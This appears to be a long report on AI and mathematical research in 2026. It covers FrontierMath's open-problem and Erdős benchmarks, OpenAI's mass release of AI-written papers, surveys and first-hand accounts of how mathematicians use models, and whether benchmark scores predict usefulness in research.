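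Lean also doesn't check attribution or exposition. A correct formalization of ProofCouncil's uncredited adaptation of Schwartz's argument would have passed. But Lean greatly reduces how much a mathematician has to read to trust a result, because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. A mathematician still has to check the whole proof after a model judge passes it.

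## Unsolved problems as tests

Most mathematics benchmarks use solved problems. Their solutions can leak into training data, or a model can find an old paper that contains most of the solution. An open problem has no known solution to leak, and a correct solution to one is new mathematics, which is valuable apart from its use as a test.

This protection has limits. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that a solution may mostly rearrange published ideas, and that even a famous problem can turn out to need only a small change to a known method. Experts may take a long time to judge how much of an AI solution is new.

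Open problems have no answer key, so testers need another way to mark solutions. Epoch AI has built two collections of these problems. In FrontierMath Open Problems, a model has to find an object that a program can check. In FrontierMath Erdős, it has to write a proof in Lean.

### Hard to find, easy to check

One entry in FrontierMath Open Problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix of order 2, because they agree only in the first position. Mathematicians believe that Hadamard matrices exist for every order divisible by four, but 668 was the smallest such order for which nobody had found one. A computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't feasibly try all 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ possible grids.

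Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a pilot version of the collection, with 14 problems, in January 2026. Some ask for a single object, as the Hadamard problem does. Others ask for a method that works for every whole number, and the program tests it on large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. Passing this test is strong evidence that the method works in general, but not a proof.

Working mathematicians contributed problems from their own research that they wanted to see solved. They estimated that between 2 and 100 people had seriously attempted each one. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, though they warned that these might be worthless.

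For the full launch in July, an editorial board of three mathematicians (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) reviewed the proposals. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four grades of significance:

| Grade | Standard | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it | A large network such that neither it nor its complement contains a certain cluster of triangles |
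| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their typical work were this good | Surfaces of a special kind with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note | A polynomial of degree 23 with the symmetry group M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know | An algorithm to decide whether a single crossing change can untie a knot |

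Some of the problems probably have no solution. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable as stated, so a perfect solver might solve only 30 to 45 of the 50. Failure on any one problem is therefore weak evidence about a model's ability.

### Who solved it?

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve only warm-up versions of the problems, which had known answers. On the unsolved versions, they sometimes attempted a solution by optimisation when a new idea was probably needed, and sometimes identified the problem as open and stopped.

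The first success came in March. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem rated moderately interesting. Three other model configurations could then solve it at least some of the time. Epoch AI removed the problem in July after deciding that it had not been notable enough. It also removed two other problems, including the knot problem in the table, because their checking programs might miss correct solutions.

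Two better-known problems were solved in August, and the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* shows how hard it was to assign credit. One concerned M₂₃, a group of 10,200,960 rearrangements of 23 objects. The task was to find a polynomial whose 23 roots can be rearranged in exactly those ways while preserving the algebraic relations between them. A team of people using AI found one. One member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally marked the other, the Hadamard problem, as solved by AI, although the solution came from three people and Claude.

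In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing a model and probably could not have solved without it. It relabelled several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions when an analysis needs only two categories, so the number of AI solutions depends partly on this choice. These collaborations may be the most relevant successes for a mathematician who plans to work with a model.

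Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the collection as a "denominator" for AI's successes because it fixes a list of significant problems in advance. The collection shows what share of these problems anyone has solved, but not how likely a particular model is to solve one, because Epoch AI retires solved problems and reports no percentage scores for individual models. In June, Epoch AI also stopped displaying failed attempts on its website.

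### Bloom's 68 Erdős problems

Bloom runs the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. In August 2026 it listed 1,217, of which 652 were open. Bloom had criticised the use of the whole site as a benchmark, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose 68 problems that he considered especially difficult and interesting. He included only problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard. His choice reflects his tastes. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers, such as {1, 2, 5, 7}, in which every pair has a different sum, including pairs of a number with itself. One new idea could settle several of these seven, though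 Bloom would be surprised if it settled them all.

Each model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove either the Lean statement or its negation, so it can still solve a problem whose conjecture is false.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none, although Claude Fable 5 had solved about 90% of FrontierMath's Tier 4.

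The scores alone barely separate the models. The 95% Wilson interval is about 1% to 10% for two successes in 68 and 0% to 5% for none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
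| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved Problems 74 and 126 every time, so its two official successes were not luck. But it failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the other problems. Rerunning a model may help with problems at the limit of its ability, but most of the problems on this list were well beyond what it could solve.

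Problem 1 is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open. The 16 subsets of the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 all have different sums, and the largest number is half of 2⁴. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 have the same property, but the largest is only 7. At 18, Erdős asked whether the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier mathematicians had found examples with a fraction of about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the answer is no. Its proof does not show how many numbers are needed to reach a given fraction. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom found a more natural way to explain it, using lattices (regular arrays of points).

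GPT-6 Astra first found this disproof during the official run, but it didn't count because the attempt cost $405, over the $300 limit. The attempt continued past the limit because Epoch AI had metered the run at another model's lower prices. With a limit of $405, the score would have been three instead of two.

The official run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 per solution. With the extra attempts, the total was more than $220,000 for five solved problems, or more than $44,000 each. A successful attempt cost as little as $47, for Problem 74, but that figure excludes the cost of failed attempts.

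The Lean requirement also lowers the scores. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof is 18 pages long, but the Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needs a deep theorem that was missing from Lean's library. A model with the same idea and a $300 budget would probably have scored zero.

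By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Erdős*. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists among its results a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours. Mathematicians already knew that the smallest number of colours needed was five, six or seven, and Bloom's list has a separate conjecture for each value. The new theorem disproves the conjecture for five, so that entry counts as solved even though the choice between six and seven remains open.

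### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written on 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 more, according to *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026).

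The number 372 includes partial results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had solutions to special cases for another 27%. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes alone, for example, would be a special case. The success rate depends on what one counts:

| Counted as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
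|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | About 335 | 8.4% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |

For a mathematician who needs a complete answer, the 5.9% is the relevant figure, though even this applies only to problems like the ones OpenAI chose. It can't be compared directly with GPT-6 Astra's 3% on Bloom's list, because Bloom chose especially difficult problems and, unlike OpenAI, required a Lean proof of each.

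Published figures for the share with Lean proofs also differ. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues put it at 42%, apparently of the 372 problems, or about 156. In November, Xena found Lean code for about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325 of the 722. The two counts probably use different units, and OpenAI had promised to add more formalizations in the meantime. Leech and colleagues also cite 45%, but as the share of problems solved in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

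In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised details of how the model had obtained the results, but it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from one prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's statistics on the number of problems attempted imply that about 3,600 have no published result. To learn where the model is weak, a mathematician would need to know which problems those were and how the attempts went wrong.

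The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 per problem with a result. The upper end is close to what Epoch AI paid for each solution in its official run. Failures could easily have cost more than successes, because a model that finds a proof can stop early.

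The most striking result was partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the important zeros of the zeta function on the line with real part ½. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above ⅞, so the number of primes up to *x* differs from its predicted value by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with *x*^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For *x* = 10²⁴, these bounds are about 10²¹ and 10¹². Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. OpenAI did not obtain this result by its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

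Many of the other results were also more general than Romik, one of Epoch AI's advisers, had expected. In comments for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Romik predicted that for at least a year AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples.

In the same comments, Bloom asked whether AI could invent new techniques or only combine existing ones. The October papers offer some evidence for both. The paper on the zeta function proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study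 of long-run behaviour. Sauer still considered the solutions deeply creative. Combining known methods in unexpected places is also a large part of human research.

### How far the results had gone by December

By December 2026, models had settled some of the most famous questions in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that the proof's Lean version has 17 million lines, and *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the proof's length as more than 250,000 pages. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). This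 theorem concerns the permanent of a square grid of numbers, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 grid, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Determinants are easy to compute even for large grids, but the theorem shows that no formula-like procedure can compute permanents with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially. No benchmark score had shown that models could contribute to results like these. FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems had typically taken their writers weeks to solve, so even a score of 98% was evidence about much smaller tasks. The best published score on Bloom's list was 3%, from attempts limited to $300. The Riemann hypothesis could not have been an entry in FrontierMath Open Problems because, as Romik had pointed out, a program could check a counterexample to it but not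 a proof.

### Missing denominators

Famous successes show that language models can solve some unsolved problems, but not how often they do. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." If a company announces ten solved problems, a mathematician with a similar problem has about a 50% chance of success if the company tried 20 problems, but only about 1% if it tried 1,000.

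When OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, it said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If nine in ten attempts had failed, the real cost per solution would have been up to $20,000. The October release was better because it at least included the total number of problems. The announcements of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP reported successes on single problems, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them.

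A reported success rate should also come with a description of the human help the model received. Mathematicians at AI companies can choose promising problems, suggest methods and recognise when a model is close to a solution. Someone with the same model but less experience directing it may do worse. Epoch AI excludes such help from FrontierMath Erdős, which makes the scores comparable, but the benchmark therefore doesn't measure the kind of collaboration that solved the M₂₃ problem.

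A more practical difficulty is that some of the models have not been released. When OpenAI published its October papers, mathematicians could read the proofs but could not try the model on their own problems. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly. Until it does, the 5.9% suggests what mathematicians may be able to use later, not what their current tools can do.

### Significance, old papers and a shrinking list

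A count of solved problems gives an obscure question the same weight as a central conjecture. Leech and colleagues report that the October papers included 90 of the top 500 open problems on one list, but AI had ranked that list. Epoch AI's human judges also changed their minds about the first problem a model solved in their collection.

Even an expert can't easily combine theoretical and practical value in one rating. One October paper describes a way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in time proportional to *n*(log *n*)^0.9999999999999 instead of *n* log *n*. If log *n* is 50, the new formula gives a value less than one part in a trillion smaller. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) does not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon, but thinks mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all these papers would find applications for some of them.

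An open problem may also have a solution that specialists have overlooked. Before any model had solved a problem in the pilot, Epoch AI warned that an existing result might already provide most of a solution, in which case solving the problem would reveal less about the model. The risk is greatest for obscure problems, since fewer people have searched the literature for solutions to them. This is one reason to prefer Bloom's list to the whole Erdős website.

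Open problems can be used up as well. Once a solution is public, later models can learn it, so Epoch AI plans to exclude problems solved before a model's training data ended. If it excluded all 17 problems solved by 29 October, 51 would remain. GPT-6 Astra would score zero on those 51, because the five problems it solved would be among those excluded. A new model could then outscore it by solving one problem, even if it could not solve any of those five.

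### How much weight to give open problems

Despite these faults, curated lists of open problems are probably the best protection against exaggerated claims of new mathematics. Bloom chose his problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve. Epoch AI also published its caveats about the pilot in advance, so nobody could later dismiss a success by inventing a new objection. When GPT-6 Astra solved Problem 1, mathematicians could be confident that the question mattered, that the proof was correct and that no person had guided the model.

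These lists are much less useful for choosing between models. Four of the five models in Epoch AI's test scored zero, although they differed considerably on easier problems. Bloom encouraged readers to look beyond the score and ask whether the methods lead to other results. He expected the answers to take years or decades in some cases, so this approach is little help to someone who needs to choose a model now.

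The tests also begin with a precise question. *FrontierMath Erdős* cites Litt's view that, in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Erdős did the work of finding the statements when he posed the problems, and Bloom did more when he chose among them.

Famous open problems are also harder than most of what mathematicians need to prove. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's problems in its official run, but it passed seven of First Proof's ten research questions in October. The First Proof result is a better guide for someone with a lemma to prove, even though it comes from only ten questions.

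## How mathematicians use models and what they report

By September 2026, at least a third of new papers in two fields of mathematics carried a statement that the authors had used AI for the mathematics itself. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, describes how he opened all 152 preprints that appeared in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September and looked for a statement about AI:

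| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |

If the statements are honest, the true share of papers with mathematical help from AI lies between 35% (if none of the authors who made no statement used it) and 91% (if they all did). De Bie thinks a third is probably an underestimate. Some mathematicians are embarrassed about using AI. In a survey that autumn, one graduate student or postdoc wrote of "shamefully" using it only when working alone.

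A larger count, Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, reports that the share rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Authors credited AI with a substantial research contribution in 6% of August preprints, about a quarter of those that mentioned it. Part of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit to using AI. Neither count shows whether AI saved authors time or improved their papers.

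### What early-career mathematicians report

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, surveyed graduate students and postdocs for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). They started with their own department, then ran a longer survey online from 17 September to 8 October. They asked colleagues at other universities to send it to departmental mailing lists, and it also spread through word of mouth and conference group chats. They received answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions, about 85% of them graduate students. Most respondents worked in pure mathematics, and most were in the US.

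Most respondents use AI in their research at least a little. From a list of tasks, 227 people ticked the ones they use AI for. The 15% who skipped this question mostly use AI minimally. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) gives the results for four of the tasks. The last column includes the people who skipped the question, on the assumption that they don't use AI for any of these tasks.

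| Task | Share of the 227 | Share of all 268 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 85% | 72% |
| Finding errors | 68% | 58% |
| Proving specific results | 54% | 46% |
| Generating complete proofs | 13% | 11% |

The commonest uses are therefore ones that few benchmarks test, while complete proofs, which many benchmarks ask for, come last.

Respondents' access to models varied. Of the 181 people who answered a question about paying for subscriptions, 62% paid at least partly out of their own pocket. About 17% of all respondents subscribed to ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Many of the others were probably describing their experience with weaker models than those at the top of the benchmark tables.

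Brandenberger and colleagues print a random half of the written answers. One respondent wrote that "AI has increased my research productivity significantly", and another found it "probably as helpful if not more helpful than my advisor". A third respondent, who had asked a model about a small lemma, called the trial "a complete and utter waste of time and money". The model correctly classified the lemma as true, but it also described the lemma as well known, failed to produce a source and gave a faulty proof.

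Twenty-seven of the printed answers describe how AI has affected the respondent's research. Brandenberger and colleagues classify ten of these as describing positive or mixed effects. Only two are mainly about a model wasting the respondent's time, and most of the others concern motivation, learning or competition.

Respondents reported very different results on similar tasks. One said that the proof of a lemma could now take an hour instead of a few days, but another got nothing useful on a small lemma. One estimated that AI had made writing code dozens or hundreds of times more efficient, while another kept receiving commands that did not exist. The difference may come from the model, the field or the way people asked, but the published answers rarely include enough detail to tell.

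Even people who benefited described drawbacks. One respondent got stuck less often but had missed some obvious observations because the model hadn't suggested them. This person wrote that it is hard to look for a sixth idea after receiving five. Another had stopped struggling through difficult arguments in papers and found it harder each time to resume.

On careers, 69.9% of respondents said that the probability of their continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

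These percentages describe only the people who chose to answer. Nobody knows how many people saw the form, so the response rate is unknown, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to fill it in. For example, *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 55% of respondents who use AI for research dislike doing so and 31% like it. If people who dislike it were twice as likely to answer, those who like it would slightly outnumber them among all early-career mathematicians. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal temperature check, not rigorous data collection.

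The survey's timing also matters because it opened shortly after news of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and almost all the answers arrived before OpenAI released its 722 papers on 6 October. One respondent had hardly thought about AI before July. Opinions and habits have probably changed since the survey.

### Useful but unwelcome

Romero also reports that 77% of respondents felt less motivated to do research because of AI, while 10% felt more motivated. This is compatible with the reports of faster work. One respondent made quicker progress on several projects at once but had become much more pessimistic, because AI might soon be better at the remaining tasks too.

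Much of the worry is about what other people will do with the same models. Even if a model helps each of its users, it can make it harder for mathematicians to work together. One research group told a visiting graduate student about a problem it had decided to solve with little use of AI. The visitor then privately sent the head of the group an AI-generated proof. Other respondents had become reluctant to share unfinished work or to list open questions at the end of their papers.

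Some respondents also disliked the work that remained for them. One had been given AI-generated proofs to check by several professors and found this insulting, because it turned a collaborator into a "machine checker". The survey asked whether people would still want a career in mathematics if their main creative task were "proof digestion", meaning everything between the formal validation of a proof and the community's deep understanding of it. According to DeepTech, more than half would rather leave. Terence Tao considers this slow work of absorbing results the most valuable part of mathematics. However, one respondent pointed out that people with permanent jobs lead the discussion about it, and doubted that anyone would pay for it on a large scale.

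Senior mathematicians disagree as well. DeepTech reports that more than 20 Fields medallists, including Tao and Peter Scholze, published a declaration in September warning AI companies not to treat unsolved problems merely as benchmarks. Over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, called the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen. He expects mathematics to become more like an experimental science, in which machines find answers and people work out why they are true. Alice Barbora Tumpach, who wrote in December for Proofs and Prompts, was relieved by OpenAI's October papers. She hopes the number of papers a mathematician publishes will stop mattering, which would leave more time to think.

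A dispute at the California Institute of Technology shows that some of these disagreements are about how people use AI, not whether they use it. Students there planned a "Mathathon" for 100 teams to use AI to attack open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against it, while another 2,000 people applied to take part or judge. After Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, they agreed on a different event. Teams would look for new proofs of known results whose existing proofs are often long and obscure, and some teams would spend two months revising their work with mentors.

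### Rating a conversation

In an interactive evaluation, people rate each response as they receive it, whereas a survey relies on their memories of using a model. An early example is *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (Collins, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Participants ranged from undergraduates to professors and tried to prove undergraduate theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4, without knowing which model they had. They could ask anything, and after each response they rated its mathematical correctness and helpfulness, each from 0 to 6. The published dataset contains 261 of these interactions.

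The ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, so correctness accounts for about 69% of the variation in helpfulness (0.83² ≈ 0.69). But the same person gave both ratings, and someone who likes a response may rate it higher on both scales, so the link between actual correctness and actual helpfulness is probably weaker.

Ratings for correctness and helpfulness were sometimes far apart. One GPT-4 response got 2 for correctness, which means multiple critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness. It outlined a correct proof and mentioned the rank–nullity theorem, a basic result about linear maps that the participant could use. Other responses got 6 for correctness and only 3 for helpfulness, often because they were much too long. In a separate case study, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noticed that GPT-4 would check that the square of a small matrix is zero by writing the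 matrix out twice, followed by the zero matrix, which is correct but uninformative.

William Hart, another of the experts, found the opposite problem. He asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))).

He suggested working inwards from the value 3. Squaring gives 9 = 1 + 2 × 4, so the next root should be 4. Squaring again gives 16 = 1 + 3 × 5, so the one after that should be 5, and the pattern 3, 4, 5, 6 soon appears. GPT-4 could follow the idea, but it made hopeless errors in arithmetic and school-level algebra every time.

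The ratings were least reliable when participants needed the most help. Before each problem, they rated their confidence that they could solve it alone. Some who had little confidence later gave wrong responses full marks for correctness. Asking people whether a model helped them can therefore produce high ratings for incorrect mathematics. Collins and colleagues suggested having outside experts also rate the conversations.

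People also changed how they used the models during a conversation. At first they usually asked for facts or single steps or, especially if they had little experience of AI, pasted in the whole problem. Later, many tried to correct the model, which would apologise and then repeat the mistake. They tended to stop once the model had clearly solved the problem or become useless. A benchmark that grades one response to one prompt would not capture any of this.

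Today's models make far fewer algebraic errors, so the exact ratings are out of date. Collins and colleagues also expected people's habits to change. More recent projects give mathematicians better models, but we learn less from them about individual responses. Zheng and colleagues gave a few mathematicians access to the harness that Marc Lackenby used. Many made new discoveries with it, but others found it less effective for their work. Many of the researchers in the Leipzig project used its chat tool, but that doesn't show how much it helped them.

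### Accounts from real projects

Some mathematicians have published detailed accounts of working with a model. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) describes a project in convex analysis, which studies functions whose graphs curve upwards like a bowl. It prints the whole conversation with GPT-5-pro, with comments on some of the mistakes. The proof uses blue text for ideas that came mostly from the model and black for those that came mostly from people. GPT-5-pro suggested the key conjecture and proved some of the lemmas, but its reasoning needed careful supervision and correction.

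In another project from 2025, Jang and Ryu used ChatGPT to prove that Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a popular algorithm for finding the lowest point of a function, produces successive guesses that converge to a single point. According to *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), they estimated that about 80% of the model's arguments were incorrect. At that rate, an expert who spent an hour checking each argument would need five hours on average to find a correct one. That can still be worthwhile for a proof that might otherwise take months, but not for a lemma the expert could prove in an afternoon.

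Dobriban gives the clearest account of how using a model affected his time. He worked with GPT-5 to find the best possible accuracy when estimating a probability distribution from partly corrupted data. The project succeeded, but *Judging What We Cannot Solve* reports that he found the model skipped details that could take him days to fill in. It is hard to say whether he saved time overall, because nobody did the same project without the model.

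In one case from the survey, a mathematician clearly lost time because someone else had used AI. A paper written entirely by AI appeared on a subject close to the respondent's project. The respondent needed to understand it to avoid repeating its work, but could not make sense of the main theorem, and none of the human authors could explain it clearly. The respondent's project had stalled for several weeks. A benchmark would count a correct proof in such a paper as a success.

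These published accounts probably make models look better than they are, because all three projects ended in a theorem. A mathematician who spends a week on a model's wrong arguments and then gives up is unlikely to write a paper about it. On the other hand, all three projects used models from 2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (October 2026) that models could produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. That hour doesn't include the time a person needs to understand the result.

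Help with reading seems to carry less risk. In interviews for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, mathematicians most often mentioned using AI to learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, used to face reading a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would be relevant. AI now directs him to the results he needs, and he feels more motivated to read them. If a suggestion is wrong, he loses only the time it took to look it up. Scientific American described most of AI's early help with Erdős problems as an improved form of literature search.

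Experience and job security also affect how useful a model is. The mathematician Matt Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that AI is a fantastic tool for him "at this stage in my career". He has used it to prove and formalize new theorems, write software, prepare teaching notes and proofread drafts. A doctoral student could do the same, but would get less practice in skills Baker already has. In *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), Etingof therefore warns young mathematicians that AI can be very productive or very counterproductive, and advises them to use it to know more mathematics.

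### Evidence for each research task

The survey answers and project accounts cover some of the nine research tasks much better than others:

| Task | Reported help | Reported failure or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | None | People avoid well-known conjectures in case a model solves them first |
| Finding definitions | None | None |
| Searching the literature | Key lemmas found quickly in textbooks of thousands of pages | Inaccurate definitions, which the model defended when questioned |
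| Testing examples | Counterexamples that showed a planned approach would fail | False counterexamples |
| Conjecturing lemmas | The key conjecture in the convex analysis project | Suggested lemmas almost harder than the original problem |
| Proving | Lemmas proved in an hour instead of days | Mostly wrong arguments, and gaps that took days to fill |
| Checking | Errors in a draft that the author would have taken much longer to find | A small error found in some code, but not the flaw in what it calculated |
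| Writing | Much faster rewriting when a result becomes more general | A paper that its human authors could not explain |
| Citing | Related papers from other research communities | A "well-known" lemma with no source |

None of these accounts describes a model finding a definition that simplified a theory or choosing a question that turned out to be fruitful. People may not ask models to do these things. It can also take years to tell whether a definition or question was good, and most of these accounts cover weeks or months. Programming is missing from the list of tasks, although it produced the largest estimate of time saved.

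Nearly everything in the table is somebody's impression. De Bie and Abrishami measured use by counting statements in papers, and the survey measured it by counting how many people use models for each task. Collins and colleagues recorded opinions about each response at the time, which are better than opinions recalled later. None of this evidence comes from comparing mathematicians who had a model with similar mathematicians who worked on the same problems without one.

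Such a comparison matters because people can misjudge how much time they save. The respondent who kept receiving nonexistent commands wrote that AI tools used language implying that they were speeding up the work when they were slowing it down. Others may not have noticed a similar slowdown. Mathematicians could also underestimate the time they save, since they may clearly remember the three days spent repairing a proof and forget the many small searches that took seconds. A fair test would also have to include the time other people spend checking, refereeing and trying to understand the results.

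## How well scores predict usefulness in research

A direct test of whether benchmark scores predict usefulness in mathematical research would need scores for several models, an independent measure of how much each model helps with research, and enough users to average out differences between people and problems. The users also shouldn't choose the model for each task, because they might save the strongest model for their hardest work and so make it look weak. No published study appears to have met these conditions.

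The number of models matters as much as the number of users, because each model supplies only one score and one average benefit. To find the 95% interval for a correlation *r* across *n* models, statisticians usually convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), and convert the results back. Suppose that a study of six models found a correlation of 0.7 between scores and usefulness. The interval would run from −0.26 to 0.96, so the scores might still be worthless as a guide. With 20 models, it would run from 0.37 to 0.87.

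### A natural experiment in programming

The closest study is of programmers. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off all access for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 who never used Fable 5.

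Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that were merged within seven days. This share was 1.4 percentage points higher when developers had Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Five ordinary model upgrades gave a similar result, with an average change of −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

The acceptance rate had little room to rise because projects were already accepting more than 90% of the changes. In a sample, 95% of the changes were accepted by the same developer who submitted them, so acceptance mostly shows that a developer considered the work finished, not how good the code was or how long it took. Hua suspects that developers mostly give models tasks that the older model can already do, and rarely the hard problems on which the newer one is better.

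The same may be true of a mathematician who uses a model to look up definitions or proofread a draft. It is less likely for someone who asks for proofs of new lemmas, because older models fail to prove many of them.

### Do benchmarks agree with each other?

If two benchmarks disagree about which models are good at mathematics, they can't both be reliable guides to usefulness. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes an early case that worried its author, a former IMO silver medallist. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that its model o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath using Python. But on proof problems from KöMaL, a Hungarian school competition, the model did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would, and as far as the medallist knew, it couldn't solve any recent IMO problem.

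One problem that o3-mini failed is whether a grasshopper can visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every positive whole length exactly once. It can do so by jumping far away, making the shortest jump it hasn't yet made, returning to the smallest number it has missed, and repeating this with longer and longer outward jumps, chosen so that no length occurs twice. Five Hungarian pupils in the eighth and ninth grades solved the problem, but o3-mini gave the wrong answer every time the medallist asked.

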